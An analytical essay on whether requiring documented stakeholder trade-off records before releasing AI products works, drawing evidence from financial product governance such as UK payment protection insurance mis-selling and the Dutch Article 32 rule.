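# Requiring documented stakeholder trade-offs before AI products are deployed: the evidence from product governance

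## What a documented trade-off requirement is

Product governance is the body of rules on how a firm designs, approves, distributes and reviews a product. Older consumer protection rules mostly concern a single sale or piece of advice. Product governance duties begin while the product is still being designed, so a firm can break the rules before it has sold anything. Financial regulators adopted such rules after mis-selling scandals, in which firms sold customers unsuitable products or misled them about what they were buying.

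A documented trade-off requirement is one part of those rules. It obliges a firm to write a trade-off record before release, stating whose interests the product serves, whose it may harm, how the firm weighed them and who decided. Similar duties now exist for artificial intelligence, a few in law and many in voluntary guidance. Supporters hope that a firm that has to name the people likely to be harmed will change the product or keep it away from them. The worry is paper compliance, where staff produce the record but neither the product nor the list of people who receive it changes.

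### The product governance cycle

*Product governance*, by the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM), lists the core duties. A firm must define who the product is for, assess how it works in various scenarios, fit the product information and sales channel to those customers, and review both the product and its own procedures. Suppose an insurer plans a cheap travel policy. Buyers answer no medical questions, and in exchange the policy pays nothing for any illness they already had.

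The insurer starts with the target market, the group of customers whose needs it designs the policy to meet. "Healthy adults taking trips of under a month" is a useful definition, while "people who travel" is too broad because it includes everyone who might want the policy. Some regimes also require a negative target market, the group for whom the product is unsuitable and who should not be sold it. For this policy, that is anyone with a heart condition, diabetes or a similar illness, who would pay the same premium and might learn in a foreign hospital that they had no cover. Some people may belong to neither group, such as a healthy student leaving for six months, and the insurer has to decide what to do about them.

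The insurer then does a scenario analysis, a written test of how the policy performs if markets or the buyer's circumstances change. It covers what the buyer gets back if she falls ill, if the airline collapses or if she cancels. The insurer uses these answers to weigh the interests involved, and a named person or committee approves the product, rejects it or sends it back. AFM says these judgements should be recorded carefully because many of them have no clear-cut answer.

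The insurer then chooses how to distribute the policy. The firm that designs a product is the manufacturer and the firm that sells it is the distributor, though one firm can be both. A booking website that offers the policy as a tick-box at checkout will sell it to everyone, including diabetics, while a broker who asks about health will not. The policy is identical in both cases, so much of the real protection depends on how it is sold.

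After release, the insurer monitors sales, claims and complaints. It should also have set a review trigger in advance, meaning an event or figure that requires it to review the product again. The trigger might be a refusal rate, such as one claim in ten turned down because of an earlier illness. AFM lists a change in the product's terms, a change in the economy and a rise in complaints as possible triggers. The post-deployment review then compares what happened to each group of buyers with what the trade-off record predicted. If the results differ from the predictions, the insurer changes the policy, changes the channel or withdraws the product, and the cycle begins again. The effort should grow with the product's complexity and impact, so a plain savings account needs much less than a complicated investment.

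### Firm against customer, and customer against customer

The insurer can face two quite different conflicts when it weighs interests, one of which is between the firm and its customers. If the insurer pays the booking website 40% of each premium as commission, it sells more policies, but buyers get less cover for their money.

A trade-off can also be between groups of customers. Excluding existing illnesses from a travel insurance policy keeps it cheap for healthy travellers, but sick travellers who buy it anyway pay for cover they can't use. Dropping the exclusion would help sick travellers and raise the price for everyone else. The insurer may earn the same margin either way.

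Conflicts between groups of customers are probably easier to miss than conflicts between a firm and its customers. A regulator knows to look for high commissions, and they appear in the accounts. But a product can create a conflict between groups even when most buyers like it and the firm sells it in good faith, and an average satisfaction score will hide that conflict. The same is true of software. A bank that makes its automated fraud filter stricter protects customers whose cards thieves have copied, but blocks more honest payments by customers who travel or send money abroad. Writing only that "customers benefit" in the record would be true, but would leave out the customers whose payments are blocked.

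### The idea in AI guidance

An early version of this requirement for AI appeared in April 2019 in guidelines from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel advising the European Commission, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines included questions for developers and deployers, and the online guide *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces those on trade-offs. The group asked whether an organisation had a way to identify the interests and values at stake and the trade-offs between them, and how it decided on those trade-offs. It also asked, "Did you ensure that the trade-off decision was documented?"

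That is the requirement in its most basic form. The list was only a pilot version, and the group warned that completing it was not evidence of legal compliance. It also left a large gap, because a company that had traded accuracy for speed could answer all three questions properly without naming any group of people who would be worse off.

The current American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 for voluntary use. Most of the product governance cycle appears in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) under other names. Organisations should document:

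- the intended purpose of a system, the types of user, and the possible good and bad effects on individuals, communities and society
- the expected benefits, and the costs of errors, including costs other than money
- the scope of use at which the system is aimed
- the likelihood and size of each effect

Under NIST's guidance, organisations should have enough information to make an initial "go/no-go decision" about designing, developing or deploying the system. NIST also wants them to plan periodic reviews, set their frequency, and have a procedure for taking systems out of use. NIST's companion playbook, *Manage*, describes formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits as standard practice. It suggests that organisations regularly assess and document the trade-offs, and record residual risks, those left unmitigated, for both the system's buyers and its end users.

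One gap between this and the financial rules is that NIST mostly describes trade-offs between properties of a system, not between people. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) gives privacy against accuracy and accuracy against interpretability as examples. Someone still has to work out which people each trade-off affects. NIST notes that where data are sparse, privacy techniques can reduce accuracy and so affect fairness. The people about whom there is little data are often a small minority, and they would presumably bear most of the loss, so a trade-off record would have to name them.

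The other difference is the standard a product must meet. AFM holds that firms should make only products that are in their customers' interests, so a Dutch firm can't satisfy the regulator by recording that it put its own interests first. NIST says that analysis can reveal a trade-off and its extent without showing how to resolve it. The answer depends on the values at play, and the organisation should reach it in a transparent and justifiable way. The organisation also sets its own limit on remaining risk, which NIST calls its "risk tolerance".

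NIST is revising the framework. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a note now at the top of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The passages on diverse teams seem vulnerable to removal, but those on documenting users, costs and effects don't obviously depend on the topics NIST was told to remove. The 2023 version remains in place for now, and NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed it when the agency last changed the page on 30 September 2026.

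The international equivalent is ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, published in May 2025. An impact assessment is a structured written assessment of whom a system may affect and how. ISO, which publishes the standard jointly with IEC, intends it to help organisations document impacts throughout a system's life, though for a trade-off record the relevant assessment is the one made before release. The table of contents has separate headings for directly affected parties, other interested parties, benefits and harms, system failures and foreseeable misuse, and measures to address the harms and benefits. An assessor who records benefits and harms for each party is unlikely to overlook a conflict between two groups of users. However, the standard is guidance for organisations that develop, provide or use AI, and it does not oblige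 them to carry out an assessment.

Stricter duties apply in some cases. The EU AI Act requires some deployers to carry out impact assessments. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank supervisor, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, which the agency calls "Super Intelligence". The headings in OCC (2026) include permitted use, performance monitoring, and documentation, so in this case an outsider with authority over the bank will review the paperwork.

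In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) cite a count of 38 distinct AI impact assessment methods by 2021. They found no consensus on what an assessment should contain, and few published evaluations of the templates. They built their own template with 14 practitioners and 6 compliance experts, and filled it in for an app that assists with meetings. Another 8 practitioners and 5 experts then judged the result more complete than a conventional report, but a report can be more complete without the app having changed.

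### Why regulators make firms plan, and why firms may only pretend to

The standard theory, from Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), sorts rules by the stage at which government intervenes. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or methods. Performance-based rules set a result and leave the method open. Management-based rules require firms to study their own risks and plan how to control them. Product governance and AI impact assessment are both management-based.

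Coglianese and Lazer argue that a planning duty makes most sense when the regulator can't easily measure the result and firms differ too much for the same rules to suit them all. Food safety is their main example. Inspectors can't see or smell most microbes, laboratory results may arrive after the meat has shipped, and every plant works differently. In the 1990s US regulators therefore required each plant to identify its own hazards, set limits at the critical points and keep records. Plant managers know where their process is weak well before any regulator does, just as insurers know their claims and AI companies know their test results and usage data.

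A firm may not want to find out what planning would reveal. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, planning costs a firm C, and carrying out the plan brings it a net payoff M, which it discovers only by planning. Without regulation, the firm plans if the expected payoff E(M) exceeds C, and acts on the plan if M turns out to be positive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that planning uncovers a saving of $1 million. Then E(M) is $100,000, and planning is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning uncovers a problem whose fix would benefit only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million fixing it. E(M) becomes 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or −$100,000, so the firm is better off not planning.

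Coglianese and Lazer think that in most cases regulators probably need separate penalties for failing to plan and for failing to act on the plan. If the only offence is a missing document, the easiest way to comply is to write a document that finds nothing. They warn that firms may treat planning as a "paper exercise" or "go through the motions". They also point out a problem that applies fully to trade-off records, which is that the hazards only the firm has the expertise to spot are often the ones it can most safely leave out.

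Their evidence from food plants is mixed. The US Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors only once a year, and in about half the visits the chosen production line wasn't running, so the inspector could check only paperwork. After three years, most processors' plans still didn't comply with the rule. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but its in-depth reviews of 47 plants found significant violations in 44, including incomplete hazard analyses in 42. Yet *Salmonella* in the meat it sampled fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures don't control for other causes. The department had also set limits on *Salmonella* itself, so the decline can't all be attributed to planning.

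Massachusetts offers a purer test because its law requires firms to plan cuts in toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans. About 80% of surveyed facilities reported doing at least some of what they had planned. Toxic emissions in the state fell by 87% between 1990 and 1999, though many other New England states also did better than the national average without a comparable law. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can bring positive results, but not significant or reliable enough ones to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

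The comparison with Massachusetts also makes trade-off records look more promising than it should. The state designed its planning process to help firms find cuts that made economic sense for them. But a trade-off leaves someone worse off, and the firm writing the record is the one that loses when protecting customers means giving up sales.

### Five questions for every case

A trade-off record can help a firm catch a harm before release or limit how many people it reaches, or it can give a regulator proof afterwards. It can also do none of these. Five questions help distinguish these outcomes.

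1. What was written before release? Documents that a firm drafts after the complaints arrive don't count, however thorough they are.
2. Did it name the group later harmed? "Vulnerable customers" is too vague if the people who lost out were the self-employed, or children under 13.
3. Did it change the product or its reach? A firm can identify the right group and sell to them anyway.
4. What in fact revealed the harm? It may have been the firm's own review trigger, or it may have been complaints, journalists, a regulator or a court.
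5. What did the duty cost? Staff time and delay are part of the answer. So are the customers who lost access to a product that would have suited them.

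## Payment protection insurance in the United Kingdom

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's loan repayments for a time if they fall ill, have an accident or lose their job. Many policies also pay out on death. British firms began selling PPI in the 1970s and sold most of it between 1990 and 2010. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) now regulates how financial firms treat customers. In *PPI complaints* (2023), it says that PPI helped some people but that firms sold it too widely, often to customers who didn't need it. By April 2021 firms had refunded more than £38.3 billion, compared with the £11.8 billion cost of an earlier British scandal, pension mis-selling.

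PPI is a good test of what a trade-off record could catch because the policy terms excluded many of the people who would lose out, so finding them required no research.

### The product and the people it excluded

Lenders offered PPI to people applying for a loan, a credit card or a mortgage, who had rarely set out to buy it. With a single-premium policy, the lender added the whole price to the loan at the start and charged interest on it. The Independent reported that PPI could add £3,000 to a £7,500 loan.

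The FCA has estimated that firms sold 45 million policies between 1990 and 2010 and collected £44 billion in premiums. *The impact of PPI mis-selling on the Financial Ombudsman Service* (Thomas, 2016), a review for the body that settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, reports these figures along with estimates as high as 60 million policies. Some sellers told customers that the insurance was compulsory, and many customers didn't know they had bought it.

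Many buyers could never have claimed for the risks that worried them most. Citizens Advice, a charity that advises the public on debt and other problems, found in its 2005 report *Protection racket* that policies excluded self-employed people and those on fixed-term contracts. Some high street lenders sold policies that excluded every claim for a bad back or a mental health problem. A single policy could also cover death, unemployment and hospital stays, each with its own age limit. One firm sold such a policy to anyone under the highest limit, so its older customers paid for some cover they were already too old to claim on.

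The Competition Commission, which investigated markets where competition seemed weak, found that insurers generally paid back 14% of PPI premiums in claims, against 54% for home insurance. At that rate, customers would get back about £420 of a £3,000 premium, and the rest would go on commission, running costs and profit. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then the consumer protection authority, cited high profits and commission rates when it proposed a full inquiry, according to the law firm CMS's *OFT consults on market reference to the CC* (2006). The consumer group Which? told a parliamentary commission that some sales staff earned six times more commission on a loan sold with PPI than on one without.

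### From the first warnings to the last refunds

Citizens Advice first warned about mis-selling in 1995, according to its *Banks ‘paying the price’ for PPI scandal*. In 1997 the Insurance Ombudsman Bureau, which then handled complaints about insurers, described customers whose claims had failed because of exclusions nobody had made clear to them. Which? raised the same problem in 1998, and the Financial Ombudsman Service warned in 2001 that sellers weren't always checking whether policies suited the buyer. In 2003 Citizens Advice found that fewer than a quarter of its debt clients with PPI could make a claim. These clients weren't typical borrowers, but the insurance was supposed to help people in their position.

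The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the main financial regulator, took over regulating general insurance sales only in January 2005. By that year firms had sold two-thirds of all PPI policies. In September 2005 Citizens Advice made a "super-complaint", a formal complaint about a whole market, to the Office of Fair Trading (OFT). Holt reported in *Insurance Times* that 85% of the charity's clients who had claimed on PPI had been unsuccessful, while the industry put rejections at 15%.

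The FSA then carried out thematic reviews, which examine one issue across many firms. After visits and mystery shopping in 2005, it warned that some firms risked selling PPI to people who couldn't make a valid claim, according to CMS's *FSA update on payment protection insurance*. Its second review, in October 2006, found that many firms still weren't explaining the cost or the exclusions. The third review covered 150 firms and found that nearly all now told customers PPI was optional, but there was little or no progress in explaining what the policy cost, whether the customer was eligible, or why an adviser had recommended it (FSA, 2007). A year later, only half of the mystery shoppers reported that staff had mentioned the key exclusions (FSA, 2008).

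The OFT referred the market to the Competition Commission in February 2007. The Commission provisionally estimated that customers were overpaying by more than £1.4 billion a year, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Regulator attacks payment protection insurance sales*. In *PPI — Final Report* (2009), the Commission announced bans on single-premium policies and on selling PPI during a credit sale or in the seven days afterwards. The FSA asked firms to stop selling single-premium PPI that May.

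Barclays appealed against the Commission's decision, and a tribunal quashed the seven-day ban because the Commission hadn't weighed the inconvenience to customers. The Commission therefore surveyed customers and published the results in *Payment protection insurance market investigation* (2010). Around 50 to 60% would find the delay less convenient, depending on the product, while 30 to 36% preferred a gap. The ban alone would cut the take-up of PPI on unsecured personal loans by around 20%. The Commission concluded that lower prices would outweigh the loss and confirmed the ban. It had carefully tried to measure the harm to customers who wanted the product, which advocates of sales limits often leave out.

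The banks also went to court over past sales. In August 2010 the FSA set standards for handling PPI complaints, and the British Bankers' Association challenged them, arguing that the regulator was applying new standards retrospectively. The High Court ruled for the FSA and the ombudsman in April 2011, and the association withdrew its challenge in May. Complaints to firms rose from about 50,000 a month to 150,000, and peaked at over 600,000 in May 2012. Claims management companies, which typically kept about 25% of any compensation, brought most of the complaints.

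The Plevin judgment of 2014 gave customers another ground for compensation. The Supreme Court ruled in favour of refunding very high commission that the seller had not disclosed, so customers might get money back even if the policy suited them. The FCA's *Payment protection insurance complaints deadline Progress Report* found that firms upheld nearly 75% of the complaints they assessed for mis-selling and nearly 66% of those they assessed in light of Plevin. The FCA set 29 August 2019 as the deadline for most complaints to firms, and reports that customers made over 32.4 million complaints in total.

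### The documents firms already produced

Firms produced plenty of documents when selling this insurance. The FSA's rules required sellers to give customers a policy summary, and advisers to write a statement of the customer's "demands and needs" explaining the recommendation. The FSA's *General Insurance and Pure Protection Products* (2006) describes problems with how firms used these documents. Some handed over the summary without saying it was important to read. In some advised sales, the demands-and-needs statement was a tick-box list, unlikely to reflect the customer's circumstances or the conversation. Some lenders sent a courier, who waited while the borrower signed and then handed over the loan cheque.

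That is paper compliance, but better paperwork of the same kind would probably have left much of the problem in place, because each document dealt with one customer on the day of the sale. None required the firm to count how many of its PPI customers were self-employed, or to ask why it was offering them the policy at all.

Firms had loose product duties. They had to treat customers fairly and manage conflicts of interest, including conflicts between customers. From 2007 they also had guidance on the responsibilities of manufacturers and distributors. The FSA later acknowledged that it had told firms to design products for a target market but had in practice concentrated on the sale. Lawyers could see the difference between product duties and sales rules. After the super-complaint, CMS's *Criticism of the payment protection insurance market* predicted that firms would hope the regulator would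 do no more than enforce its sales rules.

Penalties were small as well. By September 2007 the FSA had fined five firms specifically over PPI selling. The fines totalled about £1.57 million, or about 0.04% of the £3.8 billion customers paid in PPI premiums that year.

### What a target market statement could have contained

Suppose a lender had needed to write a full trade-off record before offering PPI with its personal loans. It could have drawn on facts that it or its insurer already held, or could have found in their own files:

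- **Employment.** The insurer had written the exclusions for self-employed and fixed-term workers. A lender that asked about a borrower's job before approving the loan could match one against the other.
- **Health and age.** The policy terms showed which conditions the insurer wouldn't cover and the age at which each section of cover ended.
- **How long people kept their loans.** One firm reviewed its lending and found that a significant proportion of its customers paid off their loans after three years. It stopped selling five-year PPI.
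- **Claims.** Insurers knew how much they paid out and how many claims they refused.
- **Where the profit went.** Bank executives later told the parliamentary commission that PPI income supported artificially cheap credit.

A usable target market statement follows almost directly. The policy suits permanent employees who are within every age limit, have no excluded condition and expect to keep the loan for most of its term. The negative target market is everyone the insurer would refuse to pay for the main risks. A scenario analysis would then have shown that self-employed borrowers who ran out of work often received nothing.

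The last item on the list involves a trade-off between customers. Borrowers who bought PPI helped to pay for low loan rates that borrowers who declined it also received. The Independent reported in *It's high-cost cover, but will it keep the rain out?* that when the comparison site moneyexpert.com added PPI to the price of loans in 2005, the lenders at the top of its own "best buy" lists dropped out of the top five. A lender could have truthfully written that PPI made borrowing cheaper, but for an honest record it would also have had to state that PPI buyers were helping to pay for the lower rates.

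### Would a firm with those margins have acted?

There is some reason to think a trade-off record would have helped. The firm that dropped five-year PPI did so after looking at its own data, which is roughly how such a record is supposed to work. Firms could also have screened out ineligible buyers easily, with a few questions and a rule that certain answers end the sale. Firms did respond to outside scrutiny. After the FSA's visits in 2007, eleven stopped selling PPI, at least temporarily, and three gave up their permission to sell it.

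A written record would also have made it riskier for firms to keep selling the policies. A manager who approves sales to the self-employed after signing a statement that the policy doesn't suit them has created evidence against the firm. Refunds eventually equalled about 87% of the FCA's estimate of all premiums from 1990 to 2010, although the comparison is rough because the two totals don't cover exactly the same policies. A board that had foreseen refunds anywhere near that scale would surely have asked for a different product.

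One argument against the requirement is that firms already had most of this information and kept selling. Consumer groups and ombudsmen had publicised the problem for years, and the FSA wrote to chief executives about it in 2005. Coglianese and Lazer's point about firms that would rather not know applies strongly here, because a lender that turned away ineligible customers would have lost part of one of its best sources of income. A bank that stopped selling PPI on its own might also have had to raise its loan rates, and would then have lost borrowers to rivals that still sold it.

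A reluctant firm could also have defined its target market as "borrowers who want peace of mind about repayments", which excludes almost nobody. Judging by the tick-box statements of 2006, many firms would probably have chosen a similarly broad definition.

The record would probably have identified the ineligible customers, but most firms would not have turned them away unless a regulator read it. Its main benefit would have been speed, because the FSA needed three rounds of visits and mystery shopping to establish what it could have learned at the start by comparing policy terms with customer records. Even so, a duty introduced when the FSA took over in 2005 would have come too late for two-thirds of the policies.

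A statement of who the product was for would also have failed to prevent much of the harm. A permanent employee in good health was in the target market but still paid a price that Citizens Advice put at about three times the cost of the cover. The statement would not have helped that customer unless the firm also had to justify the price. It also would not have stopped a salesperson from telling an eligible customer that the insurance was compulsory.

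### From policing sales to policing products

By January 2007 the FSA doubted that its PPI rules gave customers the protection they deserved, according to *FSA determined to see better practice in PPI sales*, an article in the motor trade publication AM Online. The regulator went much further in its 2011 discussion paper *Product Intervention*, in which its chairman, Adair Turner, wrote that its reliance on fair sales processes and clear disclosure had not prevented "waves of severe customer detriment".

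PPI was one of those waves, and the paper mentions it only in passing. Its detailed case studies cover investments and mortgages, because the FSA was still taking action on many of the more recent problems. But the paper's list of warning signs fits PPI closely. It includes products that people buy as an afterthought to another purchase, products that subsidise other products, and insurance whose eligibility rules exclude large groups of customers.

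The FSA said it would now examine how the largest firms designed and approved products. Its supervisors would read committee minutes, interview product staff and board members, and check whether a firm had considered which needs the product would not meet. They would also check whether the firm had stress-tested the product from the customer's point of view and acted when sales went outside the target market. Early visits had already found firms where the compliance department's approval was a "rubber-stamping" exercise.

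The paper also raised the possibility of making the existing guidance binding, and kept product bans as an option for rare cases. It rejected a general requirement for the regulator to approve products before launch. The FSA thought this would require far more staff, delay new products and make the regulator too cautious, and that customers might take approval as an endorsement. Firms would remain responsible for product design. The FSA accepted that intervention could deprive a minority of customers of a suitable product, but argued that a greater benefit to the majority could justify this.

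In November 2011 the FSA and the OFT consulted on guidance for products that might replace PPI, such as short-term income protection and agreements to freeze or waive a debt. This was the first time the FSA had issued guidance on the design of a specific product, according to Mortgage Solutions' *FSA and OFT issue consultation on PPI product design* (2011). The binding rules came later. The FCA has since applied them to other add-on cover, including guaranteed asset protection insurance for cars, and extended them through its Consumer Duty.

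## The Dutch rule that interests be weighed and the weighing shown

The Netherlands made product governance a legal duty on 1 January 2013, when British firms still worked mainly from guidance. Under Article 32 of the BGfo, the Dutch decree on the conduct of financial firms, a firm that develops a product must take its customers' interests into account in a balanced way and be able to show that the product resulted from that weighing. This is the closest legal precedent for a compulsory trade-off record. *Evaluatie wettelijke regeling productontwikkelingsproces (artikel 32 BGfo Wft)* (van Mil, van Dijk and colleagues, 2020) examined the rule's track record for the Dutch finance ministry. Most of the team came from the consultancy KWINK groep.

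### The problems that led to the rule

The best-known Dutch mis-selling scandal before the rule concerned investment-linked insurance, which combined life cover with an investment fund. Insurers sold millions of these policies, mainly in the 1990s and early 2000s. They deducted commission, administration charges and the price of the life cover from customers' premiums, and many customers learned only years later how little of their money had been invested. The Dutch press called the products *woekerpolissen*, or "usury policies".

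Some policies had a further defect that made losses worse. Suppose a policy promises €100,000 on death. When the customer's fund is worth €60,000, the insurer covers the other €40,000 and charges for that risk. If a bad market cuts the fund to €30,000, the insurer covers €70,000, so the charge rises by three-quarters and comes out of a fund half the size. Customers were unlikely to work this out for themselves, but an insurer that tested how a falling market would affect them would have found the defect quickly.

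AFM had been concerned about product design for years. In 2005 it reported that several banks hadn't organised their product development properly, as van Mil and colleagues recount. In 2009 it told parliament about savings accounts whose interest terms customers could barely understand, and pension products that in some cases would hardly produce a pension. AFM said such products kept appearing even though it took action against individual firms. Banks and insurers added product development to their own codes in 2010, and the law followed in 2013.

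### What Article 32 requires

The main duties are in the first four paragraphs of the article:

1. The firm must have adequate procedures to ensure that it weighs customers' interests in a balanced way, and the product must demonstrably result from the weighing.
2. Those procedures must cover at least the target market, scenario analysis, product information and distribution.
3. The firm must apply the same procedures to its existing products periodically, at intervals it chooses, and whenever there is a reason to do so.
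4. If a product harms customers' interests, AFM can use this paragraph to take it off the market.

The government's explanatory note adds a negative target market to these. The description of the target market should cover customers' wealth, their appetite for risk and the need the product is supposed to meet. Beyond that, firms decide how to carry out each step.

The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on the firm. To meet it, many of the banks and insurers that van Mil and colleagues interviewed have a product manager fill in a standard document with help from several departments. One or more committees then judge the document. Firms said that committees regularly sent documents back and asked for changes to the product, the target market or the communication. By their account, then, the document can lead to changes in a product before release.

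The AFM treats Article 32 as a standard for products as well as procedures, so complete documentation doesn't protect a firm whose product is bad. In practice, the regulator often starts with a product that looks harmful and then asks how the firm came to approve it.

The rule covers banks, insurers, consumer lenders and some managers of investment funds and pensions. It also covers authorised agents (which issue and manage policies on an insurer's behalf) and service providers (a sort of wholesaler between product developers and advisers) if they put products together themselves. Investment firms came under it only in 2018, with the EU target market rules for investments. Products that a firm had stopped selling before 2013 are exempt, so an insurer that had withdrawn its investment-linked policies by then had no duty under Article 32 to review them, even though customers might go on paying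 into them for decades.

### The four criteria

The article doesn't define a balanced weighing. AFM had published four criteria in 2011, after talks with the industry: cost efficiency, usefulness, safety and understandability. It recommends that firms use them to test their products.

Cost efficiency means value for money for the customer, not how efficiently the firm is run. That value can differ between customers of the same product. A fixed charge of €100 a year is 1% of a €10,000 investment but 10% of a €1,000 one, so the firm may need to change the charge or raise the minimum investment.

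A product is useful if it meets a specific, well-founded need of its target market. Every feature has to contribute to that need. This requirement is meant to discourage firms from adding extras that mainly justify a higher price.

The safety criterion allows investment risk, provided that in every scenario the firm could explain the outcome and its customers could accept it. AFM is mostly concerned with surprises, and its example of a market surprise is the leverage effect in investment-linked insurance. It also wants firms to consider what happens if a customer dies, refinances or cashes in early. Understandability means the firm can properly explain the important features and how they work.

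These criteria fill a gap that PPI exposed, because a target market statement alone does not protect a suitable customer from paying too much. The cost efficiency criterion requires a firm to ask whether that customer gets value for money. But it sets no maximum price, and a firm that wants to keep a profitable product can presumably argue that it is worth the money.

### Who knew about the duty

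Van Mil and colleagues spoke to 33 financial firms and held 18 further conversations with trade associations, consumer groups, lawyers, academics and others. They chose the firms themselves and kept the names confidential, so that firms with weak processes would have less reason to refuse. AFM, the consumers' association and the trade bodies for banks and insurers sat on the group that commented on the evaluation, but the evaluators decided which comments to accept.

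Eleven of the 33 firms were banks and insurers. Judging by the numbers, the other 22 were probably the lenders, fund managers, service providers and authorised agents that the evaluators reached in short phone calls. Article 32 clearly applied to eight of the 22, and five of those eight said they weren't familiar with product development processes. The remaining 14, all authorised agents, weren't familiar with them either, though the evaluators couldn't establish whether each put together its own products and so had to comply.

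The sample was only eight firms, and most of the firms the evaluators approached didn't take part. The result is still striking because the rule had been in force for seven years. AFM described a similar experience, telling the evaluators that few firms had their processes in order in 2013 and 2014 and that some hadn't realised the rule applied to them.

Nobody knows what share of firms complied, then or later. AFM took no baseline measurement when the rule came in and never asked all existing firms to send in their procedures. It checked applicants for new licences, but relied on information they supplied. Otherwise it followed up signs of trouble with particular products. That is a sensible way to use limited staff, and it probably found the worst products sooner than a survey would have. But a small lender that attracted no complaints could ignore the rule for years.

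Banks and insurers did better, at least on paper. They already had processes under their own codes, and when AFM examined several banks in 2016, all but one had an adequate process. Some firms said that scenario analysis and the negative target market were new to them in 2013. This is some of the better evidence that the law added anything, since a negative target market is what PPI lenders most obviously lacked.

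Firms often had good procedures but applied them poorly. AFM found firms that defined target markets so broadly that the product seemed to suit everyone, and firms that described poorly, or not at all, who should not have it. Some firms tested only market scenarios close to current conditions. AFM warned in its 2015 annual report that a review could become a "paper exercise", a phrase that Coglianese and Lazer had used twelve years earlier.

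AFM imposed no fines over product development processes during the period evaluated. It relied on conversations and warning letters, and sometimes told a firm that it intended to impose a fine or a formal instruction. Firms then improved their processes or changed the product, so AFM never had to go further. This private pressure may well be faster than a court case, but other firms learn little from it. The evaluators asked AFM to report more fully on this work, partly to give the market more guidance.

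### Products that changed and products nobody proposed

The AFM's annual reports list the products that firms changed or withdrew after the regulator intervened. The table gives the main examples that van Mil and colleagues collected.

| Year | Product | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Nine products, including a private pension, subordinated deposits and disability insurance | Varied, for example too little chance of getting money out, or undesirable policy terms | AFM took them off the market "in that form" |
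| 2014 | Funeral insurance | Customers couldn't cash in a policy early on reasonable terms | Insurers allowed early surrender |
| 2014 | Insurance for housing costs | Limits on payouts and cover | Providers changed the terms |
| 2015 | Fixed-term savings | Early withdrawal penalties, including for customers who lost their job or became disabled | Banks with about 90% of the savings market made or promised improvements |
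| 2016 | Car loans at 0% interest | The price of the car often included the cost of the credit | Lenders stopped offering them |
| 2016 | Certain products with leverage above 50 | A small price movement could produce a very large loss | Providers stopped offering them |

Firms may have brought back improved versions of the nine products of 2013, since the words "in that form" don't rule this out. Some of the nine may never have reached a customer, because AFM describes its action on subordinated deposits, where savers rank behind other creditors if the bank fails, as preventing a launch.

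The 0% car loan is a clearer case. Buyers thought the credit was free, but in many cases they paid for it through the price of the car. A lender applying AFM's criteria honestly would have had trouble justifying the loan on cost efficiency or understandability. The lenders' own weighing hadn't stopped the product, but the rule gave AFM grounds to object. AFM's investigation of car lenders, completed in 2015, led them to change course, and the loans disappeared from September 2016.

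Several firms told the evaluators that product ideas sometimes fail during the internal process, and that staff don't propose others because they expect them to fail. Van Mil and colleagues call this an anticipation effect, and they don't rule out that it is greater than the effect of AFM's visible interventions. Some firms also ran the process on products that the law didn't yet cover.

This deterrent effect is plausible, because a product manager who has to defend an idea to a committee in writing has good reason to drop a bad one early. But the evidence for it is what a few interviewees said, and firms like to appear careful. The example firms gave was that they no longer proposed very cheap "budget" products, and it isn't obvious that customers are better off without those.

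### Budget insurance

Disability insurance for the self-employed shows the difficulty. Full cover is expensive, and there is demand for cheaper policies. Suppose a full policy costs €300 a month and pays until retirement, while a budget policy costs €80 and pays for at most two years. A plasterer who can't afford €300 will probably have no insurance at all if nobody sells the budget policy. If he buys it and injures his back, he has an income for up to two years. But if he never recovers, the payments stop long before he can draw a pension, which he may not have understood when he signed.

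Van Mil and colleagues found that firms weighed these interests and came to opposite conclusions. Some thought a budget policy was a good product for people with little money, provided the firm was clear about the cover. Others thought the cover could be too thin to match what a customer could expect from the product's name, whatever the firm said in the brochure. Firms also disagreed about complex products for small groups. Some trusted careful distribution to keep such a product inside its target market, while others assumed it would always reach some people outside it.

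The evaluators don't treat this as a failure. The law was supposed to make firms look at a product from several perspectives, and two firms can do that properly and still disagree. Article 32 requires a firm to have reasons and show them, but leaves it considerable freedom to decide which reasons matter most. AFM can limit that freedom, as it did in 2013 when it acted against disability policies with undesirable terms.

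The record can expose the assumption behind a decision. The firm that sells the budget policy assumes that buyers understand the two-year limit, which it can check by asking them. The firm that refuses to sell it assumes that most of those buyers would otherwise find something better, or at least be no worse off uninsured. This is much harder to check, because the people it turned away aren't its customers. I expect mistakes of this second kind to last longer, since people rarely complain about a policy that was never on sale.

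### Reviews of existing products

AFM told the evaluators that firms took more care over new products than over reviews of existing ones. Some firms held no review, and others held one but made a decision that wasn't in customers' interests. Article 32 lets each firm decide how often to review its products. Firms generally review complex products more often, or bring a review forward if they receive complaints.

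Consumer credit from mail-order companies was the most worrying example. In January 2019 customers were behind on payments on 126,514 of these loans, or 26% of the total. Van Mil and colleagues asked how lenders could have given balanced consideration to customers' interests when developing such a product. The loan itself may have been fine but sold to people who couldn't afford it, or the number of arrears may mean that something was wrong with the loan. The evaluators thought that lenders should in either case treat over-lending as a reason to ask whether the product needed review. The lenders' trade association tightened its code of conduct in 2019.

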